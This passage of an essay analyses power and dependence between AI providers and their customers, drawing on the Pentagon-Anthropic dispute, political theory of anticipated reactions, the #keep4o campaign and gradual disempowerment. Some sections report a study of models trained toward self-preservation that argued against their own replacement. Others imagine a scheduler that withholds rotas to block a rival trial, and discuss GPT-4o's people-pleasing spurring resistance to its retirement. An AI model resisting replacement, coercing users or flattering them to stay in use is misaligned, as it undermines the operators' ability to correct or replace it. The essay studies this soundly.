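Competition limits a provider's leverage even when the provider uses it to prevent harm. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had other suppliers who had never raised its concerns. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI had already lifted their ordinary safeguards for the military's unclassified systems. If all four companies had insisted on the same two restrictions, they would have formed a coalition in Emerson's sense, and the Pentagon would have had no other source of a comparable American model. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but in a personal capacity, and their employers took on more military work.

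Such a coalition might have kept AI out of uses for which it was unsafe, but it would also have let a few companies overrule an elected government on military policy. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to do this on its own.

Providers need customers too, and sometimes many customers have the same reason to leave. Insiders quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) expected the Pentagon's label to cost Anthropic tens of billions of dollars over the coming years. The original contract was worth at most $200 million, so most of the expected loss was other business that the label put at risk. Losing a small hospital would cost the company almost nothing, but the Pentagon could influence thousands of other buyers, which made it a hub too.

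An AI company that supplies hundreds of millions of people can itself depend on one company for computing capacity and on one government for permission to operate. Anthropic trains its models on Amazon's chips and uses Amazon as its main cloud provider, and Defense One notes that moving to another provider would undo months of work. Amazon was also the source of the report that led to the June order, though nothing suggests that it wanted to harm Anthropic, and the two companies worked together on the repair.

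### What happens after someone uses leverage

Using leverage gives dependents a reason to look for alternatives. Michael responded to the Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic by seeking agreements with Anthropic's competitors on identical terms. "I want all of them," he said, because he needed redundancy. Emerson called this extending the network. Foreign governments may do the same to reduce their dependence on the United States. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to rely less on American AI later. European politicians were already promoting plans for AI of their own.

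In a 1978 essay, *Beyond Asymmetry*, Hirschman criticized his earlier book for neglecting how dependent countries might fight back. A small country's leaders think constantly about its dependence on a large one, while the large country's leaders have many other concerns. The small country may therefore work harder to escape than the large one works to keep it dependent.

But effort alone doesn't create alternatives. Nolan cites an estimate by the research firm Epoch AI that the United States and China together control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Europe's best-known AI company, Mistral, trails its American competitors. The Pentagon took seven months to replace one American supplier with others that already had comparable products. European governments that want to become less dependent on Washington would first need someone to build comparable products.

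## Influence through anticipated reactions

The Pentagon looked for other suppliers partly because it feared that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, even though Anthropic had no means of doing so.

People often adjust to what they think someone else will do, before anyone gives an order or makes a threat. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions in 1937 and returned to it in a chapter on influence in *Man and His Government* (1963). Suppose a hospital manager wants to move the patients' records to another company but drops the idea because the hospital's scheduling provider might raise its price in response. The provider has influenced the hospital, although it may never hear about the plan.

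Anticipated reactions make it hard to tell who has power by counting who gets their way. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) imagine an American president who sends Congress only bills that most members will like. Congress passes them all, and the president looks dominant, but only because he has already given up whatever Congress would reject. Similarly, if a provider grants every request from a hospital, the provider may be eager to please, or the hospital may have stopped asking for anything the provider would refuse.

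Emerson's theory explains little about how people come to expect such reactions. Samuel and Zelditch (1986), in *Expectations, Shared Awareness, and Power*, point out that it describes the structure of a relation and doesn't predict when anyone will make a demand, a promise or a threat. They argue that people form expectations about power from experience, but also from what others tell them, dealings with similar people, and tradition. A hospital that hears about another customer losing its service might become more careful with its own provider, even if its alternatives are as good as before.

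Samuel and Zelditch also think that power tends to become more stable and less visible as expectations settle. People no longer need to say what they want or what they will do if they don't get it, and the same resources produce more compliance. They present these as intuitions that a good theory should explain, not as findings.

### When the effect comes first

Suppose the manager abandons the plan in March, and the provider would otherwise have raised its price in June. The price rise seems to explain the manager's decision, but it would have come later, and because the manager gave way, it never happens. Herbert Simon raised this difficulty in 1953. Causes normally come before their effects, so an observer might look for something the provider did before March, but would find nothing.

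Simon was also working on how to identify causes in general. *Herbert Simon's Causality* describes his approach as based on intervention and invariance, which roughly means asking what would change if someone altered one part of a system and left the rest alone. In the hospital example, we could ask whether the manager would have moved the records if the provider hadn't minded.

In 1975, the political scientist Jack Nagel similarly defined power as an actual or potential causal relation between an actor's preferences about an outcome and the outcome itself. The provider already wanted to keep the records in March, so the cause again comes before the effect. Nagel had questioned earlier definitions, including one by Robert Dahl, in *Some questions about the concept of power* (1968). Samuel and Zelditch say he wanted his theory to explain Friedrich's rule.

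Nagel's definition sensibly implies that Congress had power over the president, even though it never voted anything down. If most members had wanted the bills that the president held back, he would have sent them, so their preferences helped to determine which laws he proposed.

Baldwin's *Power and International Relations* quotes Nagel's warning that anyone who treats power as a kind of causation has to name the effect. "The provider has power" is incomplete, just as "smoking causes" is, because it doesn't name one. The provider in the example has power over where the hospital keeps its records, but perhaps not over how many nurses the hospital employs.

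Emerson's definition explains why the manager cares what the provider wants, which Nagel's does not. A manager with three good alternatives to the provider could know its wishes just as well and ignore them.

### Smoke over Gary, Indiana

Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring steel cities in Indiana, had equally dirty air and similar populations in the late 1940s. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did nothing until 1962. Matthew Crenson tried to explain the difference in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). Steven Lukes, in *Power* (1974), considers the book a good example of how to study things that don't happen.

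US Steel had built Gary and was responsible for its prosperity, while East Chicago had several steel companies. Crenson argues that for a long time nobody in Gary raised air pollution as an issue because people expected US Steel to object. When activists did raise it, the company seldom intervened. One activist recalled that its executives would agree that pollution was terrible and then do nothing either way. He thought an open fight might have achieved something. In Crenson's view, US Steel's "mere reputation for power, unsupported by acts of power" had been enough to keep the issue from emerging, and the company later influenced the content of the law without taking any action.

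This fits Emerson's account of alternatives. If one steel company in East Chicago had closed a mill, its workers could have looked for jobs with the other steel companies there, whereas workers laid off in Gary would probably have had to leave town.

But Gary also had a strong party organization, while East Chicago had none when it passed its law. Crenson therefore analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Air pollution tended not to become a major issue where industry had a reputation for power, and it was also less likely to become one where industry kept silent about it. Strong parties generally held the issue back, since clean air gave them no specific favours to hand out. However, where industry had a strong reputation for power, a strong party made the issue more likely to emerge.

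Nelson Polsby objected to this kind of research because an infinite number of things fail to happen in any town, and letting outsiders choose which of them matter is likely to prejudice the results. Raymond Wolfinger added that when people don't behave as a theory of their interests predicts, either someone has exercised power over them or the theory is wrong, and we can't tell which.

Lukes replies that a researcher has to show what people would otherwise have done and how someone prevented it. He thinks Crenson does both, because most people would rather not breathe poison and because similar people in other cities did act. But Lukes assumes that controlling pollution wouldn't have put the residents out of work. In a city with one dominant employer, they might have feared losing their jobs. Crenson himself found that cities concerned about business development tended to ignore dirty air.

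If Gary's residents knowingly put up with the smoke to protect their jobs, Wolfinger's doubt about their interests would have some merit. But they would also clearly have been dependent on US Steel, since they would have kept quiet because it provided jobs they needed and couldn't easily find elsewhere.

Other explanations don't involve US Steel's power. Clean air benefits everyone a little, while the cost of providing it falls on a few companies, so each resident has a reason to leave the campaigning to someone else. Pollution may also discourage people from organizing. Hunnicutt and Henderson (2023), in *Air Pollution's Impact on Political Participation in the U.S.*, find that it reduces political participation, which they say is because it threatens public health and makes it harder for people to act together. These explanations may help explain inaction in polluted cities generally, but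 they don't explain why Gary waited 13 years longer than an equally polluted neighbour.

US Steel may also have been lucky. *Power and Luck* explains that the political theorist Brian Barry used "luck" to mean the probability of getting what you want without trying, and measured power by how much opposition an actor could overcome. A company can get its way for years because nobody happens to oppose it. To tell whether US Steel had this kind of luck or power, we would need to know what would have happened if Gary's residents had demanded clean air in 1949.

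Across Crenson's 51 cities, air pollution was less often an issue where industry had a reputation for power, which makes luck alone a less convincing explanation. Still, leaders might describe industry as powerful partly because it never seems to lose. Anticipated reactions probably account for some of the 13-year delay in Gary, but the evidence doesn't show how much.

### Punishment without a plot

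In *The Market as Prison* (1982), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that business can hold back a government even if nobody in business is trying to influence it. Suppose a new law makes factories pay to clean up their waste. Some planned factories would no longer be profitable, so their owners don't build them. Unemployment rises, voters blame the government, and the officials responsible may lose their jobs. Each owner has considered only their own business, but the effect on the government is the same as if they had conspired to punish it. Officials who foresee this may never propose the law.

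A thousand owners who never meet can together restrain a government if they all respond to the same costs. According to a review in The New York Review of Books of his earlier book *Politics and Markets*, Lindblom thought the familiar claim that markets disperse power while politics concentrates it was partly true but seriously exaggerated.

Whether this gives the owners power depends on how power is defined. Suppose they all privately supported the clean-up law but still refused to build factories that would lose money. The law would do the same economic damage, and officials would have the same reason to avoid it. The owners' preferences about the law would make no difference, so Nagel's definition wouldn't count this as power over the law. Barry might say that owners who dislike the law are lucky. But Baldwin notes that definitions of power as causation don't have to include intentions.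 His example is the US Federal Reserve, which usually raises interest rates to affect the American economy but also affects other countries.

In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988), Przeworski and Wallerstein use a formal model to examine how many government policies the expected fall in investment rules out. They conclude that the theory of structural dependence is false "in a static sense", because suitable taxes and transfers make almost any division of consumption between wage earners and owners compatible with continued private investment.

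A government could take money from owners without discouraging investment by taxing only the profits they take out for themselves. Suppose this tax is 50%, and an owner has a profit of 100 that would grow to 120 in a year if invested. If the owner takes the 100 now, they keep 50. If they invest it, they pay no tax this year, and next year they take out 120 and keep 60. Waiting a year turns 50 into 60, a return of 20%, so the tax halves what the owner receives but leaves the return on investing the same as it would be without the tax.

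The result changes if owners expect the tax before it begins. Suppose there is no tax this year, but the owner believes the 50% rate will start next year. Taking the money now leaves them with 100, while investing it leaves them with 60, so they will take it now. Investment will fall because of a law the government hasn't yet passed. A government may therefore find it harder to introduce such a tax than to keep it, and whether the tax comes as a surprise or is phased in gradually could matter as much as the rate.

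Swank's *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations* (1992) studied 16 affluent democracies from 1965 to 1984. Low business investment was associated with lower corporate taxes, especially during economic crises, but the response was small. The study measures how taxes changed when investment was low, so it doesn't capture any laws that officials never proposed because they expected investment to fall.

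### Expecting a provider to cut off the service

People may adjust to AI because they expect its controller to withdraw it, the economy to suffer if the law restricts AI, or an AI system to judge them in a certain way. Only the first expectation involves leverage in the strict sense, which requires someone who could withhold something.

The Pentagon's chief negotiator described the department's fear of losing Claude both in a memo and in public, so that fear is unusually well documented. There is much less evidence that Anthropic ever meant to interrupt the service.

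Fear of a withdrawal led the Pentagon to replace Claude rather than give way. A customer that expects a withdrawal may comply or leave, and it is more likely to leave if it has good alternatives, as the Pentagon did. A hospital with no planners and no readable records would have a stronger reason to avoid offending its provider.

Quiet compliance of this kind would be hard to document. A hospital that decides not to complain about a price, or not to give a rival provider a trial, may leave no record that its current provider influenced the decision. After customers lost Fable 5 in June 2026, they no longer had to imagine a sudden withdrawal. But a government had ordered that withdrawal, so a customer who wanted to avoid another one wouldn't necessarily know whom to please.

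### Expecting the economy to suffer

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed the bill, warning that it could slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In his veto message, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned against curtailing innovation.

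This looks like an example of Lindblom's argument, but the evidence about motive is incomplete. Newsom's main stated objection was that the bill covered models based on their size and cost rather than how risky their uses were. That may have been his real concern, or he may have worried more about losing companies and tax revenue. The veto message doesn't show how much each reason mattered. The companies also lobbied openly, so he didn't have to infer how they might react.

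The expected reaction didn't rule out all regulation. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. As in Przeworski and Wallerstein's model, a policy's design may matter as much as whether it constrains business.

SB 1047 mostly raised fears about one industry. If hospitals, banks and factories came to depend on AI, a restriction could interrupt their work as well, and far more voters would notice. Officials might then hesitate to restrict a dangerous system even if its provider said nothing and had no plans to leave, because losing the service would itself cause economic damage, as a power cut does.

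### Presenting yourself to a machine

Job applicants try to guess what an interviewer wants, and they do the same when they expect a machine to assess them. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, tested this in 12 studies with more than 13,000 participants in total. In the basic design, one group expected an AI to assess them, another expected a human, and the researchers compared how the two groups presented themselves.

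People who expected an AI to assess them emphasized their analytical qualities and played down their intuitive ones. The University of St. Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* adds that they also put less emphasis on emotional intelligence and creativity. According to PsyPost's *Job seekers mask their emotions and act more analytical* (2026), the researchers suspected that people did this because they believe machines process numbers and facts rationally and have no intuition or feeling for people.

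The applicants didn't need experience with the particular tool to react this way, and no one had to tell them to sound more analytical. They could have generalized from calculators, older software or other people's stories, as Samuel and Zelditch's account would suggest.

The comparison between AI and human assessment is good evidence that expecting to be assessed by AI changed how people presented themselves, but it doesn't show that an employer or a software company wanted them to change. An employer may have bought the tool only to save time, and may have hoped to hire someone creative.

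The researchers' advice to employers suggests that the applicants' belief is often wrong. In the American Association for Physician Leadership's *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior*, they recommend telling candidates what the tool evaluates and making clear that AI assessments can and do reward creativity and emotional intelligence. They also warn that rules requiring employers to disclose their use of AI, such as those in the European Union's AI Act, make the effect more likely. Candidates who are told that AI will assess them, but not how, have to rely on their assumptions.

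### Giving way to a reaction that would never come

Suppose an assessment tool scores applicants from 0 to 10 on analysis and on creativity and adds the two scores. One applicant would come across to a human interviewer as a 6 for analysis and an 8 for creativity, for a total of 14. Because she expects the tool to favor analytical answers, she rewrites hers and scores 7 and 4, which lowers her total by 3 points to 11. The employer also loses, because it can no longer tell her apart from a less creative applicant who would have scored 7 and 4 anyway.

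The tool would never have marked her down for being creative, but it still influenced her. In a footnote, Bachrach and Baratz propose a "rule of misanticipated reactions" for cases like this, in which someone reluctantly does what they think another person wants, then learns that they misread the other's wishes or that the other never intended to punish them.

Mueller, in *Power and Profit in Hierarchical Organisations*, describes a robber who points a gun at a man and demands his wallet. The man hands it over because he doesn't know whether the robber will shoot, even though this robber wouldn't have fired. Mueller thinks the robber has power only because the man is uncertain, and that a robot whose programmed response the man knew in advance would have no real power to command him.

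The man with the wallet is wrong about what the robber will do, but right that the robber wants the wallet. That wish helps to cause the loss, so Nagel's definition counts this as power. The applicant is also uncertain, but she is wrong about what the tool rewards. She changes her behaviour because of the tool, and the result is one that neither the employer nor anyone else wanted. Even if an AI system's reactions could count as power without any preferences behind them, this tool wouldn't have reacted as she feared.

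A mistaken expectation can last because people who act on it rarely find out it is wrong. The applicant may conclude that sounding analytical worked if she gets the job, and that she should have sounded more analytical if she doesn't. To discover the mistake, she would have to submit her original answers as well and compare the scores. Similarly, the hospital manager who never moves the records never learns whether the provider would have raised its price.

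The expectation could become accurate. Suppose the employer trains its next tool on the answers of people it has hired, most of whom tried to sound analytical because they knew a machine would read what they wrote. The new tool might learn to favour answers like theirs and mark down the applicant's creative ones, as she had wrongly expected the old tool to do.

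## Whether an AI system can hold power of its own

Even if a hospital can't function without its AI scheduler, that dependence alone doesn't give the scheduler power over the hospital. People depend on the sun more than on any company, and a modern city can't run for long without electricity, but neither the sun nor the electrical grid has power over anyone.

Emerson's theory doesn't settle whether an AI system can hold power, because it assumes that both parties are people or groups who can make demands. To hold power, something that people depend on might also need some or all of four features: the ability to withhold what it supplies, the ability to make that supply conditional on what others do, preferences that the outcome serves, and recognition that others depend on it.

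### What a power grid lacks

When demand for electricity threatens to exceed supply, automatic equipment disconnects some districts to protect the rest of the grid. But the residents can't get their electricity back by offering the equipment anything.

Withholding a service gives someone leverage only if other people can influence that person's decision to withhold it. A hospital with one heart surgeon may worry as much about her catching pneumonia as about her resigning, but only the possible resignation gives her leverage. A pay rise might persuade her to stay, but it won't prevent pneumonia.

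A system can set conditions on supplying something people depend on without holding power of its own. A prepayment electricity meter cuts off a household when its credit runs out and reconnects it when someone pays, but the meter has no stake in whether anyone pays. The power belongs to the electricity company, which sets the price and gets the money. The meter also has no power under Nagel's definition, which requires an actor with preferences about the outcome.

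Recognizing the dependence is less essential, since participants in Cook and Emerson's experiments earned more from strong positions they didn't know they held. But nobody can deliberately threaten to withhold something without some idea that others need it.

| | Can withhold | Can make supply conditional | Has preferences about the outcome | Can recognize dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Only by failing or disconnecting automatically | Only on terms its operators set | No | No |
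| Monopoly supplier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Current AI agent | Sometimes, by refusing a task | Within limits its controller can change | Disputed | Often, if it has the relevant facts |
| Hypothetical AI with stable goals | Yes, unless its controller can bypass it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Current AI agents are hard to classify. Chatbots refuse some requests, but OpenAI (2026) lists "unnecessary refusals" among the faults it is working to correct, so the company that controls a chatbot can narrow its ability to refuse whenever it likes. A hospital's AI scheduler might also refuse to publish a rota until the managers remove an illegal double shift, but the managers would then be yielding to a rule that people had chosen. The scheduler would have leverage of its own only if it withheld the rota to get something it wanted.

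### Reading preferences off behaviour

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes treating a system as having beliefs and desires, then predicting that it will do whatever makes sense given both. He thought that if this works reliably, there is nothing more to having beliefs and desires, so we can learn what a system wants by studying its behaviour. Someone playing against a chess computer does better by assuming that it wants to win than by trying to trace its circuits. We could also say that a lectern wants to stay where it is, but that predicts nothing we didn't already know, and the same is true of attributing desires to a power grid.

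On Dennett's view, the hospital's scheduler may well want to fill every shift, but it doesn't follow that the scheduler wants the hospital to keep using it. A chess program that plays hard to win does nothing to stop its owner from unplugging it. To find out whether an AI agent wants to keep operating, researchers would have to compare its behavior when someone plans to replace it with its behavior when nobody does.

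*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that researchers trained to treat their own continued operation as worth preserving. In one test, one of these models staffed a university help desk while the university was moving its accounts to a new system. The user kept asking for a short incident note. The model recommended keeping itself available throughout the move, citing its troubleshooting history and the risks of the transition. A judge scored the conversation 8 out of 10 for self-preservation and found clear advocacy but no refusal or deception.

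This model's replies are largely what one would expect if it wanted to continue, and the model could explain why the university might need it. But it withheld nothing, and the university could have ignored its advice. The test also can't show how common this behaviour is in ordinary products, because the researchers trained the model to behave this way. Other answers in the study recommended keeping the model and cited similar practical losses, but expressed no personal stake. A manager would find it hard to tell from such an answer whether the model was giving honest advice or arguing in its own interest.

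An AI system can also get what it says it wants without any leverage. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) describes how Anthropic interviews its models before retiring them. Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026, said it would like to keep writing, and a few weeks later Anthropic gave it a blog. If that answer expressed a preference, the preference helped cause the outcome, which would count as power under Nagel's definition. In Emerson's terms, the blog looks more like a gift, because Anthropic could easily have refused and the model overcame no resistance.

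### Instrument, actor or structure

*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues that AI systems have no agency in any meaningful sense, because people set the systems' purposes from outside and even the randomness in ChatGPT's answers comes from its developers' choices. It also argues that talk of independent agents distracts from the companies and authorities that use AI for their own ends. Focusing on those organizations is sound practical advice for most disputes today, since a hospital unhappy with its AI scheduler has to complain to the provider.

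Where a goal comes from doesn't determine who has power. A debt collector gets their goals from an employer but still has power over debtors, sometimes in ways the employer never intended. Lazar thinks some AI systems exercise power themselves, but adds in *Lecture I* (2024) that they are still tools of someone else's power and needn't be morally responsible for what they do.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that something functions as an actor if others have to organize their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions and can't easily bypass it. By this standard, a bank's fraud-detection system functions as an actor when it freezes an account. The definition sets aside the question of what AI systems want. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues point out that people came to treat corporations as actors because they were already negotiating with and regulating them, and that this didn't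 require anyone to believe a corporation had a soul.

A traffic light seems to pass the same test. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues could answer that the AI systems they have in mind have other qualities, such as making decisions that even their designers can't fully explain. That may be a good reason to regulate them differently from traffic lights, but it doesn't enable them to bargain. People negotiate with a corporation because it will give up one thing to get another, so a customer with a frozen account calls the bank rather than trying to bargain with its software.

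People can also face severe constraints that nobody imposes on them. Lindblom's factory owners, for example, restrained a government without meaning to. Lazar accepts that social structures can affect people much as a powerful person would, but he finds it more useful to keep the word "power" for relations between agents, because other concepts can describe what structures do to people's prospects. His distinction fits the hospital well, since nobody arranged its dependence on the scheduler in order to control its managers.

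### GPT-4o comes back for six months

GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes people who had lost a way of working and others who felt they had lost a companion. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4o would return. He called it a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that "users depended on in their workflows".

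*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days that August. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and about 27% expressed attachment to it. One user with a companion called Rui wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". A rival's chatbot is no substitute for someone who feels that way, and Lai argues that people who couldn't leave could only protest.

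The protest was also about choice. Lai found the language of rights in 52% of posts that used words such as "forced", but in only 15% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice indirectly or not at all. This is weak evidence that coercion turned private disappointment into a campaign, because the first group had only 31 posts and the whole sample came from 381 accounts.

OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users only. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that the company said it would track GPT-4o usage to decide when to retire the model. In September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o.

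On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that this could be about 100,000 people. Campaigners objected that free users couldn't select the model and that ChatGPT kept moving everyone else to GPT-5. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan favorite GPT-4o model*, OpenAI had promised substantial notice of any future removal, but users got 15 days.

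This time the protests were larger, but they failed. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and posting peaked around the February retirement. 量子位 reports that about thirty people brought hundreds of paper cranes to a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters, and that a petition had 23,930 signatures by October. The campaigners first asked for the model back. Later they asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, or at least promise not to delete them, and OpenAI had not replied.

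### Who gained from the attachment

In August 2025, users got OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o, which is power in Emerson's sense. Their subscriptions probably had much to do with it. OpenAI says it restored the model after feedback from some subscribers to its paid Plus and Pro plans, who needed more time to change how they worked and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. But a company may also give way because it is embarrassed or thinks the complaints are right, and the public evidence isn't enough to tell these motives apart.

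Attachment to a model can weaken users' bargaining position as well as strengthen it. While GPT-4o was available, a user who could imagine no substitute for it depended heavily on OpenAI, which could probably have charged them more. Once OpenAI removed the model, that user had much less reason to keep paying, so a threat to cancel was believable, but a threat from 0.1% of users is still small.

Wu's results suggest that campaigners saw few alternatives to GPT-4o. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping it, 28% said that nothing else was equivalent, while only 2% of all classifiable posts were mainly about alternatives. These figures describe people who used the campaign's hashtag, who may differ greatly from other users. An AI model classified the posts, and Wu hasn't finished checking how reliable its classifications were.

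GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for about six more months, but it gained no power, because it made no demand of OpenAI and withheld nothing from the company. Similarly, if residents stop a council from cutting down an old oak, the oak survives, but only the residents have exercised power over the council.

VentureBeat reports an argument that GPT-4o seemed to be "defending itself" through its users. OpenAI had trained the model with human feedback, which rewarded replies that people liked. Those replies won the loyalty of users, who then campaigned to keep the model. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon took the campaign as evidence that GPT-4o was unsafe, because it had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement.

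This explanation doesn't require GPT-4o to have wanted anything. If AI companies keep the models that users refuse to give up, models that inspire attachment will tend to last longer, even if they have serious faults. The February retirement shows that a company can stop this process if it is willing to upset or lose those users.

### Too costly to switch off

OpenAI could retire GPT-4o fairly easily because most people were already using a newer model. A system built into an organization's work can be much harder to remove, even if nobody is fond of it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organization without a workable alternative may find it hard to intervene, even if it has legal authority and physical access.

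Suppose the hospital discovers that its scheduler's mistakes cost 2 units a day. As in the earlier example, switching it off costs 5 units a day for the two years needed to train new planners, or 3,650 in total. The mistakes would take five years to cost that much, so a manager who expects to leave in three years has little reason to switch it off. If the hospital had kept enough planners to reduce the cost of switching off to 1 unit a day, doing so would save money from the first day. The scheduler is equally bad in both cases, so it stays in use only because the hospital lacks planners.

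Backups don't always make a system easier to stop. A second computer running the same scheduler is useful if the first breaks down, but if managers have lost confidence in the scheduler, it only gives them another machine to switch off. Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. For example, by the time the managers turn off the scheduler, other software may already have booked agency nurses for a faulty rota.

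GPT-4o may have had some of this protection too. After it left ChatGPT, developers could still use older versions in their own software. OpenAI plans to shut down the last general-purpose versions on 14 January 2027, eleven months after the ChatGPT retirement that campaigners failed to prevent. OpenAI says its notice periods give customers time to test replacements and switch. The work developers must do to change their software may therefore have kept GPT-4o running longer than the petitions did, although serving customers who pay for each use may also have cost OpenAI little.

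### From staying in place to getting concessions

A party extracts a concession when others give it something they would otherwise have refused. A load-bearing wall can't do this, even though it is hard to remove and an architect has to design around it. Similarly, if the cost of replacing the hospital's scheduler rises from 5 units a day to 50, the scheduler becomes harder to remove but gains nothing else. The provider, however, can charge more because of the increase.

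A scheduler with stable goals of its own might also use the hospital's dependence on it. Suppose it wants to keep running and has learned from staff emails that the hospital has no planners left. When the managers start testing a rival, it withholds the next rota and tells them it will publish it once the trial ends. If they cancel the trial, the scheduler has extracted a concession by withholding something they need, even if nobody at the provider wanted it to.

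The AI system might not have to make the threat. If rotas arrived late whenever the managers tested a rival system, they might stop running tests. The delays could also have an innocent cause, such as extra work for the hospital's computers during a trial, but managers who couldn't tell the difference would have much the same reason to stop testing.

The scheduler would still be vulnerable to the provider, whose computers it runs on. Suppose the scheduler depends on the provider by 9 units, and the provider depends on the scheduler by only 3 because it could run the service with another model. The provider has an advantage of 6 over the scheduler, however helpless the hospital is. The provider also has a strong reason to step in, since few hospitals would buy software that blackmails its customers. The hospital would lose this protection if the provider could no longer run its business without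 the scheduler, or if the scheduler could get computing capacity elsewhere.

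## What happens when people are needed less

The hospital lost leverage over its AI provider by coming to need it more. The scheduler also made the hospital need its planners less, so they lost leverage over the hospital. In Emerson's terms, the planners' power over the hospital equals the hospital's dependence on them. Suppose the hospital's dependence on its planners was 6 and their dependence on it for wages was 4, which gave the planners an advantage of 2. If the scheduler then cut the hospital's dependence to 1, the planners would have a disadvantage of 3. This could happen even if they never used the scheduler, and their own dependence would still be 4 because they want their jobs as much as before and have the same alternatives.

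A whole population could lose power in the same way. Governments depend on people to pay taxes, staff offices, serve in the army and accept the government's authority. Firms depend on people as workers and customers. If AI systems do the work and generate the profits that governments tax, people lose power over governments and firms, even if nobody comes to depend on AI.

### Institutions that can run without people

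Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025) make the best-known version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The title refers to humans losing influence over economies, states and culture as AI replaces human participation, without any sudden takeover. A profile of the same name by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, breaks the argument into steps. Large institutions generally serve human interests fairly well, partly because people vote and spend money, and partly because the institutions need human labour and thinking. An institution that replaces people with AI has one less reason to serve them.

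In the economy, firms adopt AI to keep up with their competitors, as Hendrycks and colleagues also argue. Later, a company's board might overrule its AI, and the share price might collapse because the AI had the better strategy. In government, politicians first use AI advisers to win elections, and officials eventually can't change public services because they don't understand the systems that run them. In culture, media companies use AI to make increasingly addictive entertainment, which changes what people want and how they vote.

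When people lose leverage in one area, they can lose it in others. For example, voters might want the state to protect their jobs, but companies that no longer need workers could lobby against it. This can happen even if AI systems never deceive anyone or disobey an instruction. In fact, obedient AI may make things worse by removing a constraint on governments that rely on human officials, which have to consider that those officials might delay carrying out a cruel order.

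### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) give two reasons why states and companies look after people. People bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten an organization's hold on power by voting or revolting. Silicon Valley companies, for example, have done their programmers' laundry because they were afraid of losing them to competitors.

Drago and Laine expect AI to remove the financial reason to invest in people. Companies would first stop hiring junior staff and then replace more senior employees, layer by layer. Governments would get more of their revenue from companies that make or use AI and gain less from educating their citizens, so they would have less reason to pay for schools, even if many parents still wanted human teachers.

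One proposed warning sign is a change in where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of revenue in OECD countries, most of which are rich. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. A rising share of corporate tax would be an ambiguous sign, though, because a company's profits can still depend on its workers.

The comparison with oil is imperfect because an oilfield keeps much of its value if somebody finds another one, whereas a better or cheaper model can quickly make an AI system worthless. Competition might therefore keep AI companies from earning anything like an oil state's income. But it wouldn't restore the planners' leverage, since a hospital that can buy cheap scheduling from five providers needs its planners as little as a hospital with only one provider.

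### What happened in oil states

*The Intelligence Curse* borrows a comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

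Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to the threat of revolt, which pushed Oman's rulers to build a welfare state. Neither government needed its people's taxes, but Oman's had to keep its people from rebelling. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would protect people from a government with AI surveillance and effective autonomous drones.

Researchers who have studied many countries disagree about whether oil and other natural resources support authoritarian rule. Ross reviews the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013) and finds robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some types of corruption. Haber and Menaldo argue in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that comparing countries with each other can't establish this, because countries differ in lasting ways that researchers may not observe. For instance,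 a weak government might deter every industry except oil and also make democracy less likely. They studied changes within countries from 1800 to 2006 and found no systematic tendency for resource wealth to favour authoritarian rule.

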